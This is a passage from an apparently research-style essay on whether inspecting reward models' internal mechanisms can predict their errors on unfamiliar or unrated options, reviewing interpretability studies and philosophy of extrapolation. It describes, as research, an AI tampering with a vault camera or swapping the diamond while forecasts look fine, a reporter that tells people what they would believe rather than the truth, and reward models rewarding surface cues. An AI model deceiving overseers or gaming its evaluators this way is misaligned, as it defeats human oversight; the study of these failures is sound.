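4. Work out what the algorithm would answer with this new value, and see whether the model gives that answer.
5. Repeat with other familiar prompts. The share of matches is the predicted reliability of the model's answer to the unfamiliar prompt.

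If $P$ projects an activation onto the chosen directions, the third step computes

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{familiar}} - P\,h_{\text{familiar}} + P\,h_{\text{unfamiliar}}$$

This is nulling with a replacement.

For example, the familiar prompt might be "Anna and Tom were working at the school. Anna decided to give a book to". The right answer is "Tom", the second name. The unfamiliar prompt has the same form but uses Chinese poets' names, and its right answer is the first name. If the model has computed "first" in the usual way, copying that value into the familiar prompt should make it answer "Anna". If it still answers "Tom" on most of the familiar prompts, the model probably handled the Chinese names differently, and its answer about them is less trustworthy.

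For this task, Huang and colleagues let the inspector take the expected position from either the unfamiliar prompt or the model's answer to it. An inspector who takes it from the prompt has already worked out the right answer, which makes a good prediction less impressive. Taking it from the model's answer avoids this problem, but the method would then miss cases where the model computes the wrong position and uses it normally.

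### How well the simulation predicted errors

The researchers changed the prompts for each task in two ways without changing the task itself. They measured each method by its AUC for telling correct answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is again guessing. One baseline was the model's confidence, the probability it gave to the tokens of its answer. Another was a probe on the last token of the prompt, trained on familiar examples to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The table shows five of the ten changes. Its confidence column gives the best of four versions of that baseline, chosen after seeing the results.

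| Change to the prompts | Accuracy of the model | AUC: confidence | AUC: last-token probe | AUC: counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI: names in Chinese | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| PriceTag: "£" in place of "$" | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| RAVEL: template in Japanese | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| MMLU: a misleading fifth option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
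| UnlearnHP: reworded request | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was best on eight of the ten changes, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier baselines. On familiar PriceTag prompts, the probe's AUC was 0.955, better than the simulation's 0.907, but it fell to 0.627 with the new currency sign. On reworded IOI prompts, the probe scored 0.444, worse than guessing. An inspector who compared the two methods only on familiar data would have chosen the wrong one for PriceTag.

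Another experiment on RAVEL varied the size of the shift. Each prompt gave two example cities from one country and then asked about a city in another. With Vietnamese examples, the model was 89% accurate, and confidence and simulation predicted its errors about equally well (0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72%, and confidence scored only 0.739 while simulation stayed at 0.931. Simulation's advantage therefore seems to grow as the shift reduces accuracy more. Because Huang and colleagues deliberately chose changes that lowered accuracy, the 13.84% may overstate the benefit for milder changes.

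The method performed worst on tasks where researchers knew the least about the model's algorithm. On familiar MMLU questions, its AUC was 0.785, compared with 0.810 for confidence alone. MMLU questions on subjects such as abstract algebra and international law share little besides their multiple-choice format, so the variable records only which option the model picked, not how it worked out the answer. For UnlearnHP, the method's advantage in the table is smaller than the variation between runs.

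Finding a variable that affects the answer isn't always enough to predict errors either. Some representations in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

Applying the method to a value model would require an algorithm for judging quality, a set of familiar options with verified scores, and a shift in the data that leaves the right score well defined. Changing a currency sign meets the last requirement, because it doesn't affect whether 5 lies between 3 and 8. For a reward model that judges research proposals in a new field, nobody has such an algorithm, and what counts as a good proposal may change with the field.

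### Predicting which reward models will depend on wording

An inspector can sometimes make a prediction from the way a model computes its score, without locating any variable. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, did this for two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model has a linear head, like most of those discussed so far. An implicit one has no head, and its reward is

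$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the language model writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the same probability before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. An answer scores highly if training has made the model more likely to write it. Direct preference optimization, a popular way to train chatbots on comparisons without a separate reward model, produces an implicit reward model of this kind.

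The two kinds can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same loss. Even so, earlier studies had found that implicit models tend to rank unfamiliar answers less accurately. To find out why, Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a rated pair changes the score of some other answer. They assumed that the hidden activations stay fixed and only the final layer learns. For an explicit model, the change is

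$$\Delta r(\text{new answer}) = \eta\, g\,\big\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \big\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the pair badly. The score rises if the new answer's activation is more like the chosen answer's than the rejected one's, whatever words the answer contains.

The final layer of an implicit model has a separate set of weights for each token. Suppose the chosen answer is "yes", the rejected answer is "no", and the test pair is "certainly" and "never". Training changes only the weights for "yes" and "no", so the reward gap between "certainly" and "never" stays at zero, even if the activations distinguish agreement from disagreement perfectly. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model is exactly 50% accurate on such unseen one-token answers. An explicit model eventually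 ranks a pair correctly whenever the widest-margin direction does, meaning the direction that best separates chosen from rejected answers in the training data.

Accuracy can fall below 50% on longer answers. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so making the chosen wording more likely can make other suitable words less likely. Training can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase of the chosen answer.

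### Paraphrases, translations and a change of subject

To test this, the researchers wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained explicit and implicit reward models, built on four small language models, to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. When the answers were paraphrased, the explicit models were right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. As the theory suggests, the implicit models had learned to prefer the original wording of agreement, and they preferred paraphrases of disagreement to paraphrases of agreement.

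The activations predicted the explicit models' success. The widest-margin direction, computed from the training answers, correctly ranked every paraphrased pair for the instruction-trained language models and about 97% of pairs for the others. Unlike most evidence from probes, this successfully predicted how a value model would rank answers it hadn't seen. However, the answers were simple, and agreement is probably easy to read from any language model's activations.

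A larger experiment trained all the layers of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The training data came from either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a set of maths problems. The table gives average accuracies.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | More of the same | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
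| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | More of the same | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The theory's clearest success is in the fifth row. The two kinds of model were indistinguishable on familiar maths, but the accuracy of implicit models fell to chance when the style of the solutions changed.

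The evidence from UltraFeedback is more mixed. Explicit models were more accurate on paraphrases and translations, as predicted, but they also lost more accuracy than the implicit models (8.7 points against 4.4). Razin and colleagues argue that ordinary test answers already differ in wording from the training answers, which put the implicit models at a disadvantage even before any paraphrasing. This is plausible, but it means that most of the difference between the two kinds of model appears without any deliberate shift in the data.

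The theory also gives no reason to expect explicit models to do better when the subject changes. It doesn't explain why implicit models trained on UltraFeedback were almost ten points better on maths and code, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open. A developer who knew only that implicit models rely on wording might have expected them to do worse on every kind of unfamiliar data.

The researchers also test other explanations for the weakness of implicit models. They argue against the idea that these models are weak because they have to learn to write good answers, which is often harder than recognising them. They prove that an implicit model can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every wrong one while its chance of writing a correct answer rises by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, so a chance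 of one in a trillion would rise to at most about one in 45 million.

They confirmed this with a puzzle whose solution is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Implicit models distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for explicit models, even though the implicit models never generated a valid route themselves.

Two other differences between implicit and explicit reward models also did not explain the gap. Implicit rewards depend on the activations at every token, whereas explicit rewards normally depend only on those at the last token. Implicit rewards also include the reference probability. The gap remained when the researchers trained explicit models on the activations at every token and implicit models without the reference probability.

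### Signs of a rule that don't produce it

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied models that fit their training data equally well but follow different rules on other data. They trained 270 small networks to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. In the training data, every valid string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, like "(())", while every invalid string failed both conditions. A network could therefore classify the training data perfectly either by counting or by checking the nesting. The test strings, such as "())(", had equal counts but bad nesting, so a network that counts would call them valid and one that checks the nesting would call them invalid.

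The researchers looked at attention heads, the parts of a network that control how much each position draws on the others. In some networks, a head distinguished positions where more parentheses had closed than opened from all other positions, which is the information needed to check nesting. The researchers identified these heads on familiar strings and predicted that networks with at least one would reject the badly nested test strings.

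Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the test strings. Of the networks that rejected most of the strings, 68% had such a head, so its absence was much less informative. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule or had such a head. Depth alone is therefore a useful baseline, but Li and colleagues report that the attention patterns improved predictions beyond those based on depth and other training settings.

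A network counted as following the nesting rule if it rejected more than half of the test strings, which is a generous criterion. Only 28 of the 270 networks rejected at least 90%. The heads thus predict whether a network follows the rule on most test strings, but that may not be enough for a value model that has to avoid rare, serious mistakes.

A second experiment used 79 language models that turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb, which are the same word in every training sentence. Having an attention head that attended to the main clause's verb predicted that a model would follow the second rule. Of the models with such a head, 76% followed the rule, and 85% of the models that followed the rule had such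 a head.

To test what the heads in the parenthesis networks do, the researchers forced all attention to spread evenly. One type of head normally attends more to positions that violate the nesting condition. Networks with this type became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as expected if the head helps to apply the rule. Another type switches between violations and other positions depending on how the string ends. Surprisingly, networks with this type became better at rejecting badly nested strings. The presence of the second type predicted that a network would follow the rule, even though the head interfered with the rule.

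An inspector who relied only on interventions would have counted that second head as evidence against the nesting rule. However, Li and colleagues could learn what the head predicts only because they had many networks whose behaviour on the test strings they already knew. An inspector with one finished reward model has no others to compare it with, and so can't tell whether a pattern goes along with good behaviour on unfamiliar data. Training many small reward models on the same ratings might provide that comparison, although the researchers warn that the role of individual heads is harder to isolate in larger models.

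An intervention's effect on familiar strings was also a poor guide to its effect on the unfamiliar test strings. Spreading the attention evenly reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). The networks probably have backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones. Reward models may have the same weakness.

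Eighteen of the one-layer networks followed a different rule, accepting every test string that began with an opening parenthesis and rejecting the rest. They could not have used this rule on familiar strings, because it misclassifies half of the invalid ones and all eighteen had at least 99% accuracy there. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that later training suppressed it only on the kind of data the network saw. All eighteen had trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to remove unused mechanisms. An inspector who examined only the mechanisms active on familiar strings would have had little reason to predict this behaviour.

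### Reward models under deliberately difficult shifts

In an earlier study, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested reward models on a much wider range of shifts. They trained LLaMA models to judge which of two responses follows an instruction better, then tested them on a different kind of instruction, using 69 such pairs of training and test sets. The models are now old, so the error rates matter less than how well the explanations for the errors held up.

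A reward model trained only on Python programming tasks was 84% accurate on questions about American history, but other test sets showed that it had not learned to recognise whether a response follows instructions. In a simplified version of one set, the instruction is to name an animal that barks, writing only in lowercase, even though using capitals would earn $100. Reward models often scored the response with capitals higher. They also scored accurate answers higher when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones.

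Clymer and colleagues noticed that across these failures, the reward models tended to prefer whichever response had lower perplexity, meaning it was more predictable to the original language model. Always choosing the lower-perplexity response matched the largest reward model's choice on 70% of the test examples, while the reward model chose the right response on only 66%. Its choices were therefore easier to predict from how closely a response resembled internet text than from whether it did what the instruction asked.

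The most obvious explanation for why perplexity predicted the models' choices is that low perplexity is a cue in the training data, where good responses are usually less surprising than bad ones. If so, reward models should share more mistakes with the perplexity rule when that rule works better on their training data. The correlation was only 0.2, which counts against the explanation. The researchers also checked whether larger models rely less on perplexity, and found that they shared more of the perplexity rule's mistakes. They suggest instead that features common in pretraining text are more salient to the model, though they say their evidence for this is weak. Christian and colleagues later found that common words score higher, which is consistent with this suggestion.

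The study also tested whether reading a judgement directly from the activations generalises better than ordinary fine-tuning. The best method was a difference-of-means probe fitted to good and bad responses. On a set of 15 difficult shifts, the probe improved on the perplexity rule by 12% and fine-tuning improved on it by 4%, while the model could achieve an improvement of about 48% with training on the test task. On familiar data, fine-tuning was more accurate, at 94% compared with 86% for the probe.

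This comparison is somewhat unfair to fine-tuning, since the 15 shifts were chosen partly because fine-tuned models did badly on them. The two methods tied at 7% over all the shifts meant only to be large, and the difference of means led by 14% to 9% over all those designed to expose a particular failure. Even so, the difference of means did about as badly as guessing, or worse, on 6 of the 15 selected shifts. Later research found that sparse features had no consistent advantage on shifted data either.

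Clymer and colleagues propose another way to predict behaviour on tasks that people can't judge: test the same training method on similar shifts where the answers are known. If reward models trained on easy maths judge hard maths well, reward models trained the same way are more likely to cope with problems harder still. This approach doesn't require understanding how the models work, and results from small models carry over to larger ones. Across the 69 shifts, accuracy for a model with 13 billion parameters correlated at 0.95 with accuracy for one with 30 billion.

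A prediction based on mechanism is worth the extra work only if it improves on this, which it might do when a task has no good analogue. The researchers acknowledge that a reward model could do well on all of their tasks by imitating human judgement, so success on them is weak evidence about tasks where human judgement is wrong.

### Predictions that need no right answer

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer for the shifted data, or at least which answer each rule would give. They did not test whether inspection predicts a value model's mistakes on options that nobody can judge.

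An inspector can test the findings without human ratings by using them to predict the model's scores on new options. Suppose an audit suggests that a reward model gives 1.5 points for each relevant fact and 0.8 for each passage in bold. The inspector can count both in a hundred unrated research proposals, predict their ranking, and then run the model to check. A second prediction, based on length alone, provides a comparison. If the audit predicts the ranking no better than length does, something else must be driving the scores of these proposals. If the audit's prediction succeeds, the inspector knows how the model arrives at its ranking, but still has no evidence about whether the better proposals come first.

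Predicting rankings is usually better than predicting individual scores, since wrong scores can still train a good policy, as they did in Michaud and colleagues' grid with two goals. If a developer plans to generate 64 answers and keep the highest-scoring one, the most useful prediction is which answer that will be.

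## Whether evidence about mechanism can justify trust in verdicts on unrated options

To trust a reward model's ranking of unrated research proposals, an inspector needs an argument that leads from the way the model computes its scores to the conclusion that the better proposals come first. That argument has five premises:

1. Inspection found the features that drive the score.
2. No feature missing from the inspector's list becomes active on the new option.
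3. The model scores the new option with the same mechanism that it used in the audit.
4. Its internal features still pick out the properties they picked out in the audit.
5. Those properties still bear on how good the option is, in the same direction and with the same weight.

A formula shows how the argument can fail. Suppose the true value $v$ of an option is a sum over its properties. Let $F_i$ be how much of property $i$ the option really has and $\beta_i$ the weight that property deserves in this option. Let $f_i$ be the activity of the matching feature inside the model, $w_i$ the weight the model gives it, and $u$ whatever else enters the score $r$. Then

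$$r - v = \underbrace{\sum_i w_i\,(f_i - F_i)}_{\text{changed meaning}} + \underbrace{\sum_i (w_i - \beta_i)\,F_i}_{\text{wrong weight}} + \underbrace{u}_{\text{unlisted features}}$$

A property that matters only for the new kind of option appears in the middle term, with $w_i = 0$. The premises about the driving features and the shared mechanism have no term of their own, because the inspector must assume them to write the score as this sum.

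### The evidence for each premise

| What has to be true | Evidence that bears on it | Does anyone have to judge the new option? |
|---|---|---|
| The listed features drive the score | Counterfactual pairs, patching, nulling | No |
| Nothing unlisted becomes active | Reconstruction error on the new option, gap between predicted and actual score | No |
| The same mechanism runs | Swapping activations between familiar and new options, as Huang and colleagues did | No |
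| The features keep their meaning | Edits that add or remove the property | Only whether it has the property |
| The properties keep their weight | Ratings, and arguments about what matters | Yes |

The evidence in the first three rows comes from running the model, so an inspector can collect it even for options that nobody can judge. It may be poor, since on unfamiliar strings some of the networks Li and colleagues trained followed a rule that they could not have been using on familiar ones. But better tools and more testing can improve it.

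A feature's meaning is harder to establish. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* gives the example of a possibly biased translation system. Suppose one neuron makes the system choose the masculine form when it translates "the doctor" into Spanish, and that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might detect doctors, which would be a bias, or men, which would be correct grammar. Both descriptions fit every training sentence and the neuron's effect on the output.

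A sentence about a male nurse would distinguish the two descriptions, and an inspector can easily write one. But to test whether a feature detects sound research design or only the conventions of one field, the inspector needs a proposal from the new field that is sound but unconventional. Recognising such a proposal may take the judgement that the model was supposed to supply.

This problem also arises in real networks. The same paper cites a study in which researchers used chat-formatted text to find a feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

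The premise about weight can fail even when the mechanism stays the same. Suppose a reward model gives a proposal 1.5 points for each step of its method that it spells out, which is what such detail is worth in ordinary proposals. A new proposal spells out four steps for making a virus spread more easily, and each step makes the proposal 1.5 points worse. The model counts the steps correctly, no unlisted feature is active, and the mechanism hasn't changed, but the score is 12 points too high because the model adds 6 points where it should subtract 6.

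Inspection can establish that the model's weight on detail is 1.5, but not whether that weight is right for this proposal. That depends on what makes research good, and the network contains only what training put there. An inspector could search for a feature that detects danger and check whether it reverses the effect of detail, but someone would first have to make the value judgment that danger should reverse it.

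### Rules that agree on every rating

The case for relying on mechanism is strongest where nothing else can distinguish a good model from a bad one. Marks (2024), in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, calls two classifiers behaviourally identical on a set of inputs if they give the same output for each one. Only one of the two reaches its outputs in the intended way. The task is to work out which will be more accurate on a wider set of inputs, without any labelled example on which they disagree.

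Marks distinguishes two versions of the task. In the relaxed version, the inspector can see inputs on which the classifiers disagree, but not the right answers. Someone with a set of unrated proposals is in this position. In the hard version, the inspector sees neither these inputs nor the right answers, as when a developer wants to know how a reward model will score whatever a policy later learns to write.

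His argument starts from how people usually supervise AI systems. They get two models to produce different outputs and decide which is better. They may first have the models debate the question or break their work into steps that people can check, which makes the outputs easier to judge. But if two models give the same outputs wherever people can judge them, better judging doesn't help tell them apart, and the remaining evidence is how each model computes its outputs.

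In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, Ord uses "hyperpolation" to mean estimating a function outside the subspace that contains the data. In the toy model of benefit and confident tone, the differences within rated pairs all lie on one line and the confident harmful answer lies off it, so scoring that answer requires hyperpolation. If the value model's weights on benefit and confident tone are (0, 2), an inspector has good reason to distrust it even though it has never made a mistake on a rated pair.

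Besides inspecting a model's mechanism, evaluators can test its training method on similar distribution shifts where the answers are known, as Clymer and colleagues propose. This also requires no labels for the options in question. But the method's results on those shifts don't show which rule a particular model learned, because models that differ only in their random seed can behave differently on unfamiliar data.

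SHIFT, the method that removed gender features from a classifier of professions, shows that this can work in practice. Of the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy, 55 seemed to concern gender, which was enough to predict that the classifier would generalise badly. A commenter on Marks's post objected that the researchers had interpreted the features using general web text, which includes women who are professors, and so had indirectly used examples that separate gender from profession. Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies alone would probably have been enough, because a feature that fires only on female pronouns is easy to recognise. He granted that those biographies couldn't strictly rule out a feature that fires on female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but thought such a feature too strange to take seriously.

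That reply is reasonable for pronouns, but it relies on the inspector's sense of which concepts are natural. That sense is much less useful for judging whether a feature tracks sound research design or the conventions of one field, because both are natural things for a network to represent.

*Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* argues that if a bad behaviour is easy to elicit and detect, methods that look inside a network are unlikely to beat ordinary training. This supports using inspection for unrated options, where errors are hard to detect. But it also means that inspection is most useful where people are least able to check its conclusions.

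Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that when an AI system may be working against its developers, evidence from its internals has to rest at least partly on behaviour to convince other people. For example, suspicious reasoning found inside the system might also predict what it does. A developer could apply the same standard to an inspected value model, and give claims about its mechanism more weight if they predict its scores and mistakes on options that people can still judge. Successful predictions would support the premises about computation, and perhaps the one about meaning, but they would provide little evidence about whether the weights are right for options of a new kind.

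### What is true and what a person would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a version of this problem in which the bad rule is especially hard to tell from the good one. In its example, an AI guards a diamond by operating the machinery of a vault. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system chooses a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the forecast still looked good.

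To forecast the picture from a camera that someone has tampered with, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow. The researchers therefore suggest adding a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answers. Two quite different reporters could result:

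- The direct translator converts what the predictor represents about the room into terms that people use.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

The direct translator and the human simulator both answer every training question correctly, so they have the same loss. On a plan that fools people, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the people who label the training data ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because the human simulator reproduces the mistake.

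Reward models have the same problem in a stronger form, because their training target is the rater's choice, errors included.

In the five-premise argument, the problem is what a feature means. An inspector might label a feature "true" because it responds to true statements, when it actually responds to statements that a well-informed person would believe. Marks expects his own method to fail here, because the two properties coincide on every input that researchers can use to name the feature. Looking inside the network then leaves researchers with a question about features that is as hard as the original question about outputs.

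One response is to look for cases where the bad rule depends on information that the good rule doesn't need. Marks suggests measurement tampering as one such case. A classifier that follows the cameras must always depend on information about the cameras, whatever the input, while one that follows the diamond needn't use that information. An inspector can check whether an answer depended on the cameras without having to distinguish truth from belief. Another comment on the post similarly suggests checking whether a feature for how smart the person asking is affects which answer the classifier gives, and not just the wording. A reward model that imitates its raters might likewise use features for who the rater is or what the rater can check.

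An inspector could also change the predictor's internal record of where the diamond is while leaving the forecast video alone. This would change the direct translator's answer but not the human simulator's. The inspector would have to find the record first, however. ARC describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and the AI may not store "where the diamond is" in a form that a person would recognise.

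Such a test is also less useful as a training target than as a check after training. ARC's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's internal state. Its counterexample is a reporter that uses the state as a random seed to choose among the possible worlds that fit the video. This reporter's answers vary with the state without becoming more honest. An inspector who knew what each change to the state represented could catch this reporter after training, because its answers would change in the wrong ways.

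Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned many language models to have behaviours that the researchers had selected, then trained a single small add-on that makes all of them report what they learned. The add-on also worked on models fine-tuned in very different ways, and it achieved the best results so far on an existing auditing test. This is encouraging for finding cues that developers would recognise once told. For distinctions that people can't check, the reporter's problem recurs, because the add-on's training examples are behaviours that researchers understood well enough to select.

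### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers in other sciences have long had to draw conclusions about things they can't study directly. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews *Across the Boundaries*, a 2008 book by the philosopher Daniel Steel about such inferences. For example, researchers may study rats to learn whether a substance causes cancer in people. To justify the inference, they have to know that rats and people are alike in the relevant respects. But knowing that seems to require knowing how the substance acts in people, which would make the rat study unnecessary. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

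Extrapolating from a value model's rated options to its unrated ones is like extrapolating from rats to people. An inspector has to establish that the features keep their meaning and weight on the unrated options, but this seems to require knowing how good those options are, in which case the inspector wouldn't need the model.

Steel's solution is comparative process tracing, which compares the two cases only at the stages where they are likely to differ. Aflatoxins, poisons from mould, cause cancer in rats, but researchers had found no such effect in mice and couldn't deliberately expose people. So they compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxified it very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Rats were therefore the better guide to people, and the researchers concluded this without tracing the whole process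 in humans.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains why comparing part of the process can be enough. Suppose the poison can cause cancer only through one late stage. If exposure changes that stage in people, then any earlier differences between rats and people didn't block the effect, so researchers don't need to compare the earlier stages.

This method suits a value model's computation even better than it suits biology. The inspector can run the model on an unrated proposal and record every activation without harming anyone. In a reward model with a linear head, everything that affects the score must pass through the final activation. The inspector can check the mechanism on the new option without knowing how good the option is, so the check is not circular. The circularity applies to the link between an option's properties and its value, which lies entirely outside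 the network.

Khosrowi doubts that process tracing escapes the circle in cases like that one. He also notes that the philosopher Reiss questions whether it did so even for aflatoxins. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and some had developed liver cancer, so researchers were looking for the cause of something that had happened. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation, as opposed to predictive extrapolation, which concerns an intervention the target population has never experienced.

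His example is free bed nets, which reduce malaria in one population if people hang them properly. In a second population, people may use the nets for fishing. If nobody there has ever had a net, researchers can't learn from data on net use and infection what people would do with one. They could find out by handing out nets, but then they would be measuring the effect directly instead of extrapolating it.

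When nobody has judged options of a given kind, an inspector has to predict whether a property still counts as it used to, because there are no past judgements of such options to check for signs that it does.

Khosrowi also separates differences between populations that a simple adjustment can handle from those it can't. If smaller classes help more when teachers are good, and the second population has weaker teachers, researchers can reduce their estimate of the benefit. This assumes that teacher quality affects the benefit in the same way in both places. Extra tuition might help pupils in one school and harm them in another, where classmates look down on those who need it. Adjusting for the amount of tuition would then make the prediction worse. Similarly, an inspector can correct for new proposals containing twice as much detail as the rated ones, but only if detail still counts in the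 same direction.

The best reply is that a developer can gather partial evidence from the target without learning the whole answer. Khosrowi suggests testing the insecticide on mosquitoes from the second area and asking people there how they would use the nets. A developer could similarly ask specialists whether a control group matters in the new field, or whether a detailed protocol makes a proposal better or more dangerous, even if none of them can judge whole proposals. Khosrowi warns that such reports can be unreliable and won't show how large an effect is. A developer could learn from them that a weight has the wrong sign, but probably not whether it should be 1.5 or 0.8.

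### When a feature changes direction

In moral philosophy, holism about reasons is the view that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may count the other way. Jonathan Dancy is its best-known defender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example that a remark's being funny may be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or no reason either way.

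Holists name the parts of the context that change how much a feature counts. A receptive audience is an enabler, which allows the humour to count in favour of the remark. An unduly sombre mood is an intensifier, which makes the humour count for more. If the remark would also offend someone, that may be a defeater, which makes the humour count for nothing rather than merely being outweighed. All three change $\beta_i$ in the formula. If a reward model learned its weight for humour from everyday conversations, that weight may not suit a eulogy.

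Holism is a claim about what is possible, however, and it allows that some considerations count the same way in every actual case. It means that the inspector can't assume a weight is right for a new option just because it was right before, but it doesn't show that the weight is wrong for any particular option.

Philosophers have also argued that some reasons never change direction. In *Ethics without reasons?*, Crisp (2007) objects that Dancy's examples are not of ultimate reasons. Crisp also objects that some principles are hard to see as varying, such as the principle that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action. *Particularism and Moral Theory*, by Cullity and Holton, discusses a weak particularism on which only some considerations vary.

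If they are right, an inspector should ask which kind of feature drives a score. A low score given because a plan would cause suffering is more likely to remain justified in unfamiliar cases than a high score given because a plan is detailed, confident or funny. Most of the features researchers have found in reward models are of the second kind, which matter, if at all, because of something else they usually accompany.

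Another reply is to add facts to the reason until it counts the same way in every case. On this view, the reason is that the remark is funny, inoffensive and welcome to its audience, not just that it is funny. One worry about such "whole" reasons, noted in the encyclopedia, is that large combinations of facts seldom recur. This would be a serious problem for a value model, because if the true features are large combinations, an unrated option will often have one that appeared in none of the ratings. The weights would be stable, but the model would have had no chance to learn the ones it needs.

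Other critics accept holism but deny that it leaves morality without rules, since a finite list of reasons and defeaters might still describe how reasons behave. A neural network can learn such rules because its earlier layers can combine humour and offence before the head adds up the points. The inspector can then check whether the combination affects the score. But new defeaters are most likely to occur in new kinds of options, and the network learns only those that occurred in rated options, while the inspector tests only those that someone has thought of.

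The encyclopedia also describes an argument that gives more reason for optimism. Some people judge new moral situations reliably. If they can do so only because they track a limited number of considerations that interact in regular ways, then value has enough of a pattern for a model to learn in principle. Even then, a particular model might have learned a simpler pattern that fits the same ratings.

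Dancy's view also challenges the assumption that value is a sum. As Berker describes them in *Particular Reasons* (2007), particularists deny that any finite rule describes how the reasons in a situation combine into a verdict. If they are right, a model that adds up points for features has the wrong form, however carefully a developer sets the weights. Berker objects that without such a rule, it is hard to explain what it means for a consideration to count in favour of anything. This is a good reason to resist the most radical kind of particularism, but it doesn't show that value is a sum, because a finite rule could still let the weight of one consideration depend on many others.

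### What a passed inspection is worth

An illustrative calculation shows how these doubts limit the value of inspection. Call a value model sound if it relies on the intended features, and suppose that before any inspection the chance of this is 0.5. An inspection passes a sound model with probability 0.9 and an unsound one with probability 0.3. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is sound after it passes is

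$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75$$

Even a sound model can be wrong about unrated options, because its features may have lost their meaning or their proper weight. Suppose a sound model picks the better of two such options 60% of the time, and an unsound one does so half the time. Its verdict is then right with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.575$$

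The inspection halved the chance that the model was unsound, but it raised the probability that the verdict was correct only from 0.55 to 0.575. A perfect inspection would have raised it only to 0.6.

If $q$ is the chance that the model is sound, $s is how often a sound model is right, and an unsound model is right half the time, the verdict is right with probability $0.5 + q\,(s - 0.5)$. Inspection raises $q$, but the resulting gain in accuracy is proportional to $s - 0.5$.

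| State of the evidence | Chance that the model is sound | Verdict right if $s = 0.6$ | Verdict right if $s = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the inspection | 0.125 | 0.513 | 0.55 |
| No inspection | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Passed the inspection | 0.75 | 0.575 | 0.80 |
| Known to be sound | 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

If a sound model is always right when meaning and weight carry over and guesses when they don't, then $s = 0.6$ means they carry over for only one unrated option in five. With $s = 0.9$, they carry over for four in five, and the same inspection is worth ten points. Nobody can directly measure this share for options that people can't judge. Evidence that raises it, such as specialists' answers about which properties matter, may therefore be worth more than a more thorough inspection of the network.

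The calculation may be too optimistic because, when a property's relationship to quality reverses, the model systematically ranks the worse option higher and so does worse than guessing. It may also be too pessimistic, since an unsound model will often be right where the cue still goes along with quality. If sound and unsound models were both right 60% of the time, learning that a model is sound would add nothing.

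A second inspection with the same error rates as the first, and independent errors, would raise the chance that the model is sound to 0.9, but the chance of a correct verdict to only 0.59. If both inspections used the same list of cues, they would tend to miss the same ones, and the second would add much less.

### Why a cue counts for more than its absence

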